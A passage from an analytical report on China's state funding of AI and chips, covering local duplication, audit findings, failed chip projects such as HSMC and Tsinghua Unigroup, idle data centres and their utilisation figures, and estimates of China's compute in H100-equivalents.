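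By the summer of 2025, China's leaders were publicly criticising the rush. According to Fu, Xi Jinping complained at a July conference on cities that local governments always proposed AI, computing power and electric cars. He asked whether all the provinces should "really be developing in these directions". Guangxi, a southern region with little AI industry, had joined in, and its party secretary had said that it "cannot be absent" from AI.

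Fortune reported that on 29 August Zhang Kailin, an official at the planning ministry, promised to avoid "disorderly competition" and a "follow-the-crowd" approach to AI. At the same briefing, the ministry said it would keep issuing vouchers to help companies pay for computing power, according to Nurmamat's *China doubles down on AI*. Days earlier, the State Council had set a target of more than 70% adoption of AI-powered devices across various industries by 2027. Local officials therefore had both a general warning against copying and a numerical target for AI adoption, and they could show progress much more easily on the target.

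The warnings are good evidence that leaders thought duplication was a serious problem, but they included no estimate of how much money it had cost. Wang writes that Beijing's wider campaign against destructive competition has had no meaningful results so far.

### Overcapacity as a strategy

Wang herself thinks much of this waste serves a purpose. When too many companies make the same thing, prices fall, customers adopt the technology sooner, and the survivors become efficient enough to sell abroad. Her main example is electric cars. About 500 ventures appeared between 2015 and 2019, helped by subsidies, tax breaks and easy licences. Roughly 400 closed after subsidies began to shrink in 2020. In 2025 BYD, one of the survivors, sold 38% more battery-electric cars than Tesla.

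The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, objects that industrial policy sometimes produces a winner but usually produces far more losers, at great cost. That is a fair objection to the claim that the policy paid for itself, but Wang doesn't make that claim and calls the system largely inefficient at generating returns. For forecasting how strong an industry will become, the surviving companies matter more than the investors' losses.

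The argument applies fairly well to robots, which companies also make in factories from parts that get cheaper as volume grows. It also applies to the use of AI models. Wang reports that the Hundred Model War cut the price of using Chinese models by more than 90%, and in February 2026 Chinese models processed more text than American ones on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. But cheap models can be popular without being the most capable, and a developer that cuts its prices that much may have less revenue to spend on training its next model.

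Frontier training differs from car making, where a hundred small firms can each sell a competitive car, because it needs a great many accelerators working on one model. Suppose a country has 100,000 accelerators, and a single developer could use them all to train a frontier model in three months. If 100 developers had 1,000 each, the same training would take each of them 25 years. In practice, they would each train a smaller model, and the country would have no frontier model.

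Orders from hundreds of car makers also gave battery companies a reason to build more factories. Demand from Chinese AI developers can't increase the supply of accelerators so easily, because export controls limit both the chips developers can buy and the chips Chinese factories can make. Extra buyers therefore mostly raise the price. When a developer gives up, others can buy or rent its accelerators, but they can't recover the months those chips spent on a redundant model.

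Still, one advantage of the crowded field of 2023 was that it left room for DeepSeek, then a new lab funded by a hedge fund. An official who had to choose a single national champion would probably have picked a larger company. It makes sense to let many developers try with small budgets and then give most of the chips to the best few. Something like this has happened since, as 01.AI stopped training its own large models while DeepSeek raised more than 150 billion yuan ($23 billion) in 2026. Private investors did most of the early selection. Local governments may be worse at it, because an official whose promotion depends on local results has little reason to let the city's own developer close so that one in another province can have its chips.

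## Audits, prosecutions and failed chip projects

Every June, China's National Audit Office reports to the national legislature on how the government spent its money. These reports barely mention investment funds. *国务院关于2024年度中央预算执行和其他财政收支的审计工作报告* (2025) contains only one finding about them, that the finance ministry had failed to recover 492 million yuan ($68 million) of principal owed by the sub-funds of a central fund of funds that helps turn publicly funded research into products. A year earlier, *国务院关于2023年度中央预算执行和其他财政收支的审计工作报告* (2024) reported that the ministry had wrongly recorded a payment of 1.18 billion yuan ($167 million) into the same fund as spending on goods and services.

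These sums are tiny for a sector with trillions of yuan in commitments, but they aren't evidence that the sector is well run. The audit office concentrates on the central budget and a few other subjects, which in 2025 included flood defences, pensions and school buildings, while most guidance funds belong to provinces and cities. Xinhua's summary of the June 2026 report doesn't mention the funds, although auditors had examined policies on finance for technology companies. According to Caixin, the office named four banks whose technology finance products did not match the label.

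Caixin also reported that audits of 2025 budgets in several provinces found state-owned companies had controlled the risks of their outside investments poorly or had engaged in "financing trade", which means lending money disguised as buying and selling goods. Some provinces now rank state companies' investments alongside local debt as a priority risk. The findings concern state companies in general, but those companies supply much of the state's venture money.

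### Idle money and false reports of spending

Auditors have published much more about the budgets and bonds that pay for industrial policy. The state capital budget is the closest of these to guidance funds, and Fujian, for example, allows its funds to draw on it. In 2025 the National Audit Office reported that nine central state companies had left idle or diverted 4.83 billion yuan ($670 million) of the 11.5 billion yuan ($1.6 billion) they had received from this budget over about two years. The finance ministry had handed out some of the money in blocks for broad aims such as "strategic industry development", and companies put together projects afterwards to claim it. One claimant inflated its projects to obtain 800 million yuan ($110 million) and put all of it into financial products and similar uses.

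The share of money with problems varies widely between audits:

| Money examined | Amount, billion yuan | Share with problems |
|---|---|---|
| 41 central departments and their units, 2023 | 582 | 3.9% |
| 42 central departments and their units, 2024 | 620 | 4.5% |
| 39 central departments and their units, 2025 | 621 | 2.2% |
| State capital budget, nine central companies | 11.5 | 42% |

The first three rows include rule breaches that wasted no money, and the last row covers only nine companies. None of these rates can be applied to guidance funds, but the 42% figure shows that a large part of a budget for strategic industries can fail to be spent on its intended purpose.

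In nine provinces, auditors found 132.6 billion yuan ($18.4 billion) of irregularities in local governments' special bonds, which mostly pay for infrastructure. These included 65.2 billion yuan diverted to uses such as basic public services and state companies' debts, and 19 billion left idle or wasted. Another 46.4 billion yuan ($6.4 billion) involved false reports of spending. Guangze county in Fujian uploaded two obviously fake vouchers to claim that it had spent 115 million yuan ($16 million) on projects where it had spent nothing. Reported spending may therefore need checking, especially if officials are under pressure to spend quickly.

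Disguised borrowing is harder to spot because it looks like investment. Suppose a city company puts 200 million yuan into a fund and a bank puts in 800 million as a limited partner. The city privately promises to buy out the bank after five years and pay it 6% a year in the meantime. The bank has in effect lent the city 800 million yuan, but the loan appears in no debt record, and the whole fund counts as a billion yuan of industrial investment.

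Chinese ministries banned such promises in 2017. The planning ministry banned disguised loans again in its January 2026 rules, and a fund manager quoted by Xinhua said the State Council's June guidance on private funds did too. The repeated bans suggest that the practice has survived, but they don't show how common it is.

### Wuhan Hongxin

The best-known failure of local chip investment is Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing (HSMC). It was founded in Wuhan's Dongxihu district in November 2017 and planned to invest 128 billion yuan (about $19 billion). It aimed to make chips with a 14-nanometre process, then a 7-nanometre one, which no factory in mainland China could do at the time.

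HSMC had two shareholders. Beijing Guangliang Lantu, a private company only a few weeks older than HSMC, held a controlling 90%. It was supposed to contribute 1.8 billion yuan ($270 million) but paid in nothing. A district-owned investment company held the other 10% and paid in its full 200 million yuan ($30 million), so all the paid-in capital came from the public shareholder.

HSMC gained credibility in 2019 by hiring Chiang Shang-yi, a former head of research at TSMC, as chief executive. That December it held a ceremony for the arrival of a lithography machine from ASML. Within weeks it had pledged the machine, still unused, to a local bank for a loan of about 580 million yuan ($84 million). A subcontractor was already suing over unpaid construction bills, and a court had frozen the project's land.

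According to Wuhan's list of major projects, HSMC had completed 15.3 billion yuan ($2.2 billion) of investment by the end of 2019, or 12% of the plan. This probably overstates the cash spent, since Chinese investment statistics can include work not yet paid for. Because shareholders had contributed so little capital, most of the investment must have been covered by public support, loans and contractors' unpaid work.

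In July 2020 the district government warned publicly that the project had a large funding gap and could stop at any time. Chiang left that summer and later called his time there a nightmare. The district took over the whole company in November, and in February 2021 HSMC told its remaining staff to leave. It had put up factory buildings but never produced chips commercially.

The district could have asked for proof that the private partner had the money before construction began. Its officials probably knew too little about chips to judge the plan, and Chiang's reputation may have reassured them. They also had reasons to continue, since each new building added to the district's investment figures and stopping would have meant admitting a loss of public money.

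In October 2020 a spokesperson for the planning ministry criticised chip companies with "no experience, no technology and no talent" and the local governments that had rushed to back them. The ministry promised to hold people responsible for major losses.

HSMC shows how far a project can get with a local government's backing and a famous name. It is weaker evidence about guidance funds, because its public shareholder was a district investment company and the Big Fund never invested. The loss was at most a fraction of the 128 billion yuan that headlines about the collapse tended to cite.

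### Tsinghua Unigroup and YMTC

Tsinghua Unigroup, by contrast, owned real businesses when it failed. Tsinghua University held 51% of it through a holding company, and Unigroup's chairman, Zhao Weiguo, held most of the rest through his own firm. From 2013, Zhao bought chip designers and other technology companies, largely with borrowed money. The group's liabilities reached about 200 billion yuan ($29 billion) by mid-2020. That November it defaulted on a 1.3 billion yuan ($198 million) bond, and in July 2021 a court accepted a creditor's request to restructure it.

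A group of investors led by JAC Capital and Wise Road Capital took over Unigroup in 2022 under a rescue plan worth about 60 billion yuan ($9.4 billion). Unigroup's subsidiaries, including the phone chip designer Unisoc, mostly kept operating.

YMTC, the memory maker that Unigroup set up in Wuhan in 2016 with the Big Fund and investors from Hubei province, did better still. It was making 64-layer flash memory in volume by 2019, and by 2022 it had a chip with more than 200 layers, close to the best in the world. That December, the United States put YMTC on its trade blacklist. State investors responded by raising the company's registered capital by 49 billion yuan (about $7 billion), of which the second phase of the Big Fund contributed 12.9 billion. YMTC has since started a third factory project.

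YMTC and HSMC both started in Wuhan within 18 months of each other, but YMTC had shareholders that paid in large sums and a working chip factory to build on, at XMC. The Wuhan government had backed XMC since 2006. XMC gave YMTC engineers and manufacturing experience, although it had struggled for years and would probably have been judged a waste of money in 2012.

YMTC's success matters less for AI than it may seem, because the company makes flash memory, which stores data, and accelerators need a different, very fast kind of memory. A successful chip investment doesn't necessarily relieve the shortage that limits AI developers.

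In May 2025 a court in Jilin province gave Zhao a suspended death sentence, which normally becomes life imprisonment. It found that he had embezzled state assets worth more than 470 million yuan ($65 million) and caused the state to lose another 890 million ($123 million) by steering business to associates. Unigroup collapsed mainly because it bought too many companies with borrowed money. Zhao's crimes can't explain the collapse, since the two sums together are less than 1% of what the company owed in 2020.

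### The Big Fund investigations

In July and August 2022 the Communist Party's anti-corruption agency announced investigations into several people who ran the Big Fund. They included Ding Wenwu, the fund's general manager, and Lu Jun, a former president of Sino IC Capital, the company that chose and managed the fund's investments. Several of Lu's former colleagues at Sino IC also came under investigation. The announcements used the standard phrase "serious violations of discipline and law", which often refers to bribery, and gave no sums.

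A fund manager can profit from public money without taking any of it directly. Shares in a private company usually rise in value when a national fund invests, so anyone who knows about the deal in advance can buy some first in a relative's name. In 2025, the National Audit Office described a similar scheme involving a former head of a provincial securities regulator, identified only as Ling. He and others used relatives' accounts to buy shares in three unlisted companies, helped the companies through the listing process, and later sold shares for hundreds of millions of yuan.

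Corruption of this kind can distort which companies a fund chooses, but it can also accompany a sensible investment. The Big Fund's factories kept operating after its managers were detained. Working out how much chipmaking capacity China lost to the corruption would require knowing which deals the managers would have made without it.

Sino IC managed both earlier phases, but in the third, set up in May 2024, it manages only the Huaxin Dingxin fund. A venture firm under the state investment group SDIC manages the Guotou Jixin fund, and Guozhi Investment manages the national AI fund. Sino IC therefore controls about two-fifths of the money in those three funds. Six large state-owned banks promised 114 billion yuan ($15.7 billion) to the third phase, one-third of its capital.

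This arrangement limits the damage one corrupt manager can do, and the investigations probably influenced it. It also gives supervisors three sets of managers to watch.

### How common failure is

HSMC was not the only chip project to stall. In October 2020, Outlook Weekly, a Xinhua magazine, reported that six chip projects, each worth at least 10 billion yuan ($1.5 billion), had stalled in five provinces in little more than a year. That is a lot for such a short period, but the magazine did not count the projects that were still going, so its figure can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

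Journalists notice a half-built factory more readily than one that opens on schedule, which makes waste look more common than it is. But some waste goes unreported. A fund that puts 50 million yuan into a mediocre software company and gets half of it back eight years later will probably never appear in a newspaper. Prosecutions are an even poorer guide, since their number depends on where investigators choose to look. In the year to mid-2025, national auditors referred more than 430 major cases of all kinds for investigation, involving 63 billion yuan ($8.8 billion). A year later, Xinhua reported just over 260 cases, involving more than 91 billion yuan ($13.4 billion). It is hard to tell from these figures whether corruption rose or fell.

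A fair count would start with every project that a fund backed in a given year and follow them all for a decade. For the Big Fund, that would include YMTC and SMIC as well as the disappointments. For the internet regulator's fund, it would include the 36 out of 100 companies that have listed. A fund can usually sell its shares in a listed company and recover some money, though a listing doesn't prove that the company is technically strong.

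Even that count would be a rough guide to AI capability. A fund could lose money on most of its investments and still strengthen China's chip industry if one of them became a second SMIC. A fund that earned respectable returns from listed software companies might add no compute.

### The rules of 2025 and 2026

In its January 2025 guidance, the State Council told local governments not to set up funds to lure companies from elsewhere, and encouraged them to reduce or drop requirements to reinvest locally. It also told them to judge a fund on its whole portfolio over its whole life, so that one failed project or a bad year would not count against managers who had done their job properly.

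That last change conflicts with the response to the scandals. After a wave of investigations, a cautious official will want buy-back clauses and companies that already make a profit. The guidance asks officials to be patient and accept that many early investments will fail, but they may doubt that an auditor will excuse those losses ten years later.

A year later, the planning ministry issued rules on where funds can invest. Funds must keep to industries that national plans encourage, and may not invest in those the government is restricting or phasing out. Local funds are supposed to build on their area's existing strengths and avoid copying others. These rules should stop a fund from financing an outdated steel mill, but they do much less to stop thirty cities from backing AI, because AI is on every list of encouraged industries.

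In June 2026 the State Council's general office went further, in guidance covering the whole private fund industry. It banned new county and district funds except, Xinhua reported, those that have a real need and get approval from the level of government above. Provinces should not, in principle, create a second fund of the same type. The office also told state-owned companies to stop setting up funds indiscriminately. Officials may have worried that a city barred from opening a government fund would get one of its companies to open one instead.

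Evidence of compliance is mixed. Tang Jincao of the FOF Research Centre told China Securities Journal (2026) that 53% of the guidance funds set up in 2025 allow their sub-funds to run for more than ten years. He called the count incomplete and gave no earlier figure for comparison. Sub-funds allowed to run that long may still exit earlier, because buy-back clauses are common.

In the same article, the investor Zhang Yichen urged governments to assess funds over at least three to five years and to judge their investments as a whole. The State Council had asked for much the same 14 months earlier, so this was evidently not yet normal practice. Xinhua reported in June 2026 that some state funds had drifted from their intended role, and in November a commentary on the finance site CNFOL was still calling for government funds to return to their policy purpose.

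The ban on luring companies may be the hardest rule to enforce, since a city can describe almost any fund as support for innovation. In October 2026, 21 months after the ban, 01.AI agreed to move its headquarters to Linping in return for investment. The deal may have been legal, because the guidance restricts why a government may set up a fund and doesn't forbid a company to move. But it looks much like the practice the State Council wanted to end.

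## Surveys and reports of idle data centres

Chinese public money also pays for computing directly, through data centres. Much of the construction took place under or alongside Eastern Data, Western Computing, a plan the central government launched in February 2022. It aims to move computing work from the rich coastal provinces to the west, where land and electricity are cheap and cooler weather makes the machines easier to cool. According to *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, an article in The Strategist, some western solar power costs as little as 0.19 yuan (2.6 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, against up to 0.43 yuan (6 cents) in parts of the east.

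The plan has eight hubs, regions where the government wants to concentrate data centres (Hanso 2025, *More Than Meets the AI*). Three are on the coast, around Beijing, the Yangtze delta and the Pearl River delta. The other five are Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu, Guizhou and the area around Chengdu and Chongqing. The hubs contain ten clusters of data centres between them.

The plan predates ChatGPT, and its designers intended it as much for storage and ordinary cloud services as for AI. From April 2023, companies rushed to stockpile AI chips and build data centres to house them. They announced more than 500 data-centre projects between late 2023 and early 2024, according to Sixth Tone's *Can China's Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?* Many of the builders were new to the business, including property investors looking for other investments. Even counties joined in. Dong'e, in Shandong,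 planned a computing centre costing 1.5 billion yuan (about $210 million).

According to MIT Technology Review figures from March 2025, cited in EMARKETER's *From boom to bust*, more than 500 projects of all sizes were announced in 2023 and 2024, and more than 150 of them were running. Because a data centre usually takes two or three years to build, the other 350 or so had not necessarily failed. By June 2026 China had more than 500 AI data centres in use and nearly 400 more planned or being built, according to National Data Administration figures in Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026).

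### Who paid for them

Guidance funds seem to have paid for very little of this. Hanso lists 29 organisations that have invested in the hubs or use them, including Huawei, Tencent, five banks and the three state-owned telecom operators, but no guidance fund. The telecom operators use their own budgets, the central government contributes from its budget and from ultra-long treasury bonds, and local governments can borrow.

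By June 2024, direct investment in the eight hubs had passed 43.5 billion yuan ($6 billion), according to the head of the National Data Administration. He said this had led to more than 200 billion yuan ($28 billion) of investment in all, a total that presumably includes a lot of private spending. A larger figure, 400 billion yuan ($56 billion), was a projection and not a budget. Sixth Tone gives it as the planning ministry's estimate of the plan's overall cost, but Hanso reports it as an expected yearly increase in investment across the computing industry.

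Procurement documents are better evidence. Reuters reviewed them in July 2025 and found that state spending on computing centres rose from 2.4 billion yuan ($340 million) in 2023 to 24.7 billion ($3.4 billion) in 2024. Another 12.4 billion yuan ($1.7 billion) followed in 2025, mostly in Xinjiang, which is not one of the eight hubs. Huxiu's *警惕算力泡沫* (2026) counts more than 430 billion yuan ($59 billion) for 128 projects in the first quarter of 2025 alone. That figure includes private projects and is presumably what their sponsors hoped to spend.

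The same documents show more than 100 cancelled projects in the 18 months to July 2025, compared with 11 in all of 2023. The source of this number is clear, but it doesn't measure idle capacity, because a government that cancels a project before construction avoids building an empty data centre.

The state's share of the capacity is also large. Guo (2026), in *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”*, attributes 28% of the market to the three state-owned telecom operators, 25% to public cloud companies such as Alibaba and 22% to specialist computing providers. That leaves about a quarter for computing platforms owned by local governments. The telecom operators make money overall, and Guo finds most of the idle capacity among the local government platforms, smaller providers and older data centres.

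### What the utilisation figures measure

Published figures for how much capacity is in use range from under 5% to over 70%, mainly because they measure different things. Many refer to racks, the cabinets that hold servers. A rack counts as filled once it holds equipment, even if the equipment isn't switched on. In Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026), Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, proposes checking separately whether a chip is in a rack, whether it has been assigned to a customer, and whether it is steadily doing useful work.

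| Figure | Origin | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% used | State Information Centre, by October 2024 | General processors in privately held servers |
| Up to 80% unused | Chinese news outlets, by March 2025 | Newly built computing capacity; method not stated |
| 34–41% used | Beijing telecoms association, May 2025 | Racks in three western clusters |
| 20–30% used | Four anonymous sources, July 2025 | Data centres; method not stated |
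| 36.8% used | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), for 2025 | Hours of AI accelerator time |
| About 30% used | Tencent Cloud, mid-2026 | Output of AI accelerators compared with their rated speed |
| 71.4% filled | Industry ministry, June 2026 | Racks in computing facilities of every kind |

The lowest figure is for general processors, which run websites and databases, not for AI accelerators. Che reported it in *Tech war*, an article about a glut of AI data centres, so a reader could easily misapply it to AI accelerators.

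The 80% figure is the best-known estimate of idle capacity and one of the weakest. MIT Technology Review took it from Chinese outlets, and it referred to newly built computing capacity. In 2026 a JPMorgan report, *Beyond the Benchmarks*, cited an estimate that up to 80% of China's data centres might be idle. This may well be the same figure with "newly built" left out, which would extend a claim about recent construction to the whole country. Guancha's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (2026) objects that the JPMorgan version lumps AI centres together with ordinary server hosting, cloud services and supercomputers.

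Reuters' sources for its 20–30% utilisation figure had reason to know, but none explained what they were counting. The Strategist compares 20–30% in some western centres with an official goal of more than 60%. Hanso describes that goal as a target for racks, so a centre could meet it and still leave most of its chips unused. The evidence also looks stronger than it is because articles repeat the same example. Science and Technology Daily first reported on a western centre with 1,000 accelerators, where fewer than half the racks are full and the installed servers are less than 30% used. Several articles about the glut have since cited the same centre.

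The best figure for AI data centres comes from CAICT, a research body under the industry ministry. It divided the 1.4 billion accelerator-hours used in 2025 by the 3.8 billion available, which gives a utilisation rate of about 37%. But the count probably covers only part of the country. One accelerator provides 8,760 hours a year, so 3.8 billion hours is equivalent to about 434,000 accelerators running all year. *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (Zhou and Tang, 2026) reports official AI capacity of 2,185 exaflops in June 2026, up 177% in a year, which implies about 789 exaflops in June 2025. (An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second.) To supply 789 exaflops, each of the 434,000 accelerators would have to be nearly twice as fast as Nvidia's H100, and most of China's accelerators are slower than an H100.

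The missing capacity may include the private clusters of the large internet companies. Huxiu reports that Alibaba's chief executive says almost no card in the company's cloud is idle, so counting such clusters would raise average utilisation.

Tencent Cloud's figure of 30% is similar but measures something different. According to Zhang Jin, who runs its solutions business, the chips on average carry half of a full load and work at 60% of the speed they should, so they deliver 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of their rated output. *警惕算力泡沫* concludes that 70 of every 100 yuan spent on computing is running idle. By Zhang's formula, though, idleness accounts for 50 of those 70 yuan and slow running for the other 20, and no data centre runs at its rated speed for long. If both organisations are roughly right, accelerators in the centres they looked at were busy between a third and half of the time.

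Guo compares the 36.8% with a vacancy rate of about 1% in North American data centres. This exaggerates the difference between the two countries, because the vacancy rate counts only space that nobody has rented. An American company can rent a whole building and still leave some of its chips idle.

### Why accelerators stand idle

The simplest explanation is that many builders started without a customer. Huxiu points out that local governments judge a computing centre by its investment, number of racks and rated capacity, while the companies that might use it care about the hourly price of computing. Hanso reports that Zhongwei, a city in Ningxia, is trying to fix this by rewarding builders only once they have found clients and installed the equipment.

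Demand also changed while the centres were being built. In 2023 many planners expected hundreds of companies to train their own large models. By 2025, according to Sixth Tone, only about a tenth of the 144 companies that had registered models in 2024 were still investing in large-scale training. Most of the others needed to adapt an existing model or run one for customers. Running a trained model, called inference, needs a different kind of service from the long, steady rentals the builders had planned for.

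Guo reports that centres with Nvidia or Huawei Ascend chips are running at nearly full load, while most of those with smaller brands stand idle. Developers have written most AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, so moving a model to another chip means rewriting and testing parts of that software, and it may still run less well. Many government-backed centres bought Chinese chips anyway. Export controls limited the supply of Nvidia chips, and Che reports that officials gave tacit orders to favour domestic hardware.

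Some centres have usable hardware but can't run it properly. Economic Daily's *“算力荒”“算力躺”并存怎么破* (2026) describes projects whose staff didn't know the chips' basic software. Utilisation stayed low until the manufacturer's engineers came on site to tune the system, then rose above 80%. The article doesn't give the number of projects with this problem, but it shows that some idle capacity can be recovered without buying anything.

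Size has a less consistent effect on use, and a large cluster without a good operator can evidently be as idle as a small one. In Guo's figures, the best centres with around 1,000 accelerators are 60–85% used, but most state-owned and western centres of that size are only 25–45% used. Clusters with 10,000 or more accelerators have filled over 70% of their racks, but their servers are only 25–40% used.

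Another issue is the distance between AI computing and demand. Official figures in ITHome's *中国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS，算力设施整体上架率达71.4%* (2026) show where the computing is, and Guo gives market estimates of where the demand is.

| Region | Share of AI computing, June 2026 | Estimated share of demand |
|---|---|---|
| East | 55.9% | 74% |
| Centre | 10.6% | 12% |
| West | 32.6% | 11% |
| North-east | 0.9% | 3% |

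The west's share of data centre capacity is three times its share of demand. Data from some regions takes 100 milliseconds to reach Shanghai, while the national plan's target is 20. Light travels 2,000 kilometres through fibre in about 10 milliseconds, so distance alone can't explain the delay. Indirect routes are part of the problem. According to Hanso, data from the Qingyang cluster in Gansu goes west to Lanzhou and then south-east to Xi'an before heading for the coast.

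A delay of 100 milliseconds is far too long for a self-driving car, but a person waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer would hardly notice it. Distance is therefore probably a weaker explanation for idle AI centres than many accounts suggest. Cost may matter more. A private line carrying one gigabit a second costs about 160,000 yuan ($22,000) a month, and for some computing tasks the line accounts for 75% of the total cost, which can easily cancel the saving on electricity.

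### Why ten small clusters don't make a large one

Suppose a developer uses 10,000 accelerators to train a model with 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the model. In a common method, each group of accelerators processes different text and calculates how every parameter should change. The groups then average their results and start the next step. In one building with fast connections, a step might take 10 seconds.

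If the same accelerators were split across ten cities, with 1,000 in each, every cluster would have to send out 200 gigabytes after each step, at two bytes per parameter. That would take 1,600 seconds, or almost 27 minutes, over the one-gigabit line. The accelerators would calculate for 10 seconds and then wait for the transfer, so they would be working less than 1% of the time. A line a hundred times faster would cut the wait to 16 seconds, but the accelerators would still be idle more than half the time.

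Developers can reduce the traffic by letting each cluster train alone for, say, 500 steps before they average the results. Even with the slow line, the accelerators would then work about three-quarters of the time. But the ten copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, which can make the finished model worse. The obstacle is therefore more one of cost and quality than an absolute limit, and better methods or faster lines would reduce it.

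Training across clusters is harder when their chips differ. If nine clusters finish a step in 10 seconds and the tenth takes 20, the other nine have to wait. The run would go faster without the tenth cluster, unless engineers gave it a smaller share of the work. Poor connections cause similar delays inside a single building. Guancha suggests that 1,000 accelerators with weak links and crude scheduling may get less done than 200 in a well-tuned cluster.

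Inference doesn't have this problem, because each user's question can be answered separately. Each of the ten clusters can run its own copies of the model, and together they can serve about ten times as many people as one could. Small clusters are also good enough for adapting a finished model to a particular business, training small models and trying out ideas. They can still help a frontier developer indirectly, because serving users on them leaves more of a large cluster free for training. China had 42 large AI clusters at the end of 2025, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), so most of its 500-odd AI centres are suited to this supporting work at best.

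### Approval rules, vouchers and a national network

In early 2025 the planning ministry began a nationwide assessment of data centres. It tightened scrutiny of projects planned after 20 March that year and banned local governments from taking part in small computing projects, Reuters reported. It also planned to require a signed agreement to buy the computing power and a minimum rate of use, though Reuters' source didn't give the thresholds. According to The Strategist, data centres should be at least 60% used, and no city may get a new large one while its existing centres run below 50%.

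A purchase agreement is the most useful of these conditions, because it makes a builder find a customer before building. A minimum rate of use is easier to get around, particularly if officials measure it in racks. The ban on small local projects came when the centres announced in 2023 and 2024 were already finished or under construction.

Local governments have tried to create demand with computing vouchers, which cities began issuing in 2023. A voucher covers part of a company's bill for rented computing. A start-up with a 30% voucher that rents 1 million yuan ($140,000) of accelerator time pays 700,000 yuan, and the government pays the rest. One new data centre in Zhengzhou gave free vouchers to local technology companies.

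Vouchers help companies that are short of money, but not those that need different chips. They may also send customers to the wrong places. According to The Strategist, Beijing, Shanghai and Chengdu offer more generous vouchers than poorer western cities, so the subsidy is largest where computing is already in demand. Economic Daily calls for governments to subsidise users through vouchers instead of subsidising builders, which would at least let customers decide which centres survive. Since November 2025, data centres that use Chinese chips have also been able to get electricity discounts of up to 50%. These discounts make less efficient hardware cheaper to run, but they don't give customers a new reason to rent it.

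The most ambitious response is a national computing network. The industry ministry and the three telecom operators are working on a platform that would sell spare capacity from many data centres as a single cloud service. Customers would state how much computing they needed, and the network would supply it from wherever capacity was available. A CAICT engineer's slides gave 2028 as the target for connecting public computing nationwide to a common standard.

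Progress so far is mostly in making the capacity visible. At a conference in July 2026, the computer scientist Gao Wen said that 70% of the country's computing was now in a single database that shows in real time what each centre is doing. Gao described this as the first of three stages. Being listed in the database doesn't let a company in Shanghai run its model on a chip in Gansu. *警惕算力泡沫* says about the same share is already connected to the network, which sounds much further along.

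Zhou and Tang report that telecom operators and others have built more than 70 fast links around the hubs in the past two years, but that network performance between those hubs has improved by only 10%. Guo counts 578 connected computing pools across all 31 provinces and warns that efficiency drops sharply when a task runs across different makes of chip. The network could send inference work to idle centres well before 2028, but it is much less likely to combine them into a system that can train a frontier model.

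### The position in late 2026

The market for AI accelerators has changed since journalists described a glut in early 2025. TechSpot reported then that owners of surplus accelerators were trying to sell them but finding few buyers. By October 2026, Guo reported that some high-end cards that had been fully written off after five years were worth 70% of their original price. Use of AI had grown sharply in between. According to the National Data Administration, Chinese AI models processed about 100 billion tokens, or word fragments, a day in early 2024 and more than 140 trillion a day in March 2026.

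This makes one popular explanation for the idle centres out of date. Sixth Tone blamed DeepSeek, whose efficient models seemed to show that China needed fewer data centres. More efficient models reduced the computing needed for each answer, but people and companies then asked for far more answers. Economic Daily reported in November 2026 that a leading model developer had stopped accepting new subscribers because it was close to the limit of its computing capacity.

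Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, describes a shortage of advanced capacity while some low-end and mid-range capacity goes unused. Guo estimates demand for high-end AI computing in 2026 at about 2,577 exaflops, more than the 2,185 that China had in June, counting all idle chips. Such estimates are very rough because demand depends on price, but the better operators' full order books also suggest that demand exceeds supply.

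*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) supports this picture with an independent count. Their research firm, SemiAnalysis, tracked more than 1,000 facilities building by building and found over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, with high vacancy alongside a shortage of AI capacity. They attribute this partly to the industry having grown up renting small amounts of space to many customers, while AI companies want whole buildings. ByteDance alone occupies about a fifth of the country's capacity, nearly all of it rented. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent about 136 billion yuan ($20 billion) on investment of all kinds in the second quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier.

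An interior location doesn't by itself leave a data centre idle, either. Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia with cheap power and a short distance to Beijing, has attracted several of the largest technology companies. Huxiu puts its capacity at 12.5 gigawatts, ten times the 2025 level, but that includes planned data centres. Most of it must still be unbuilt, because 12.5 gigawatts would be about half of China's data-centre capacity, and Ulanqab doesn't have that much.

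In *Backlash vs boom*, Chen (2026) found that towns and counties were still competing for data centres in July 2026, and sometimes beating major cities to them. Some of these projects will have ByteDance or Alibaba as a tenant before construction starts. A signed tenant and the make of chip are much better signs of useful computing than the size of the investment. A county centre without a tenant or suitable chips may eventually serve chatbot users, but it adds almost nothing to the computing available for training a frontier model.

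## Estimates of China's AI compute and who paid for it

China's official total for AI computing, 2,185 exaflops in June 2026, includes accelerators that nobody is using. Analysts outside China have made their own estimates from sales records, customs data, satellite images and court cases. Most use the H100-equivalent (H100e), a unit that compares each chip with Nvidia's H100 accelerator, which first shipped in 2022.

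### What an H100-equivalent measures

The conversion is simple:

H100e = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)

*AI Chip Owners* is by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the chips and money behind AI. It converts chips to H100 equivalents (H100e) using their speeds for 8-bit arithmetic, or for 16-bit if a chip can't do 8-bit. Huawei's Ascend 910C counts as about 0.76 H100e, so 1,000 of them count as about 760. One of Nvidia's newer B300 chips counts as about 2.5.

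Comparing chips by peak speed ignores differences in memory. Nvidia's H20, designed for China to comply with export controls, has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic power but very fast memory. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100e even though the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at running finished models.

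The unit also doesn't account for the connections between chips. Huawei makes up for slower chips by connecting more of them. Its current system has 384, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. A system due in late 2026 will connect 8,192, but distant chips will share links that can become congested. According to Epoch AI, Huawei hasn't published the figures needed to judge how well that system will work.

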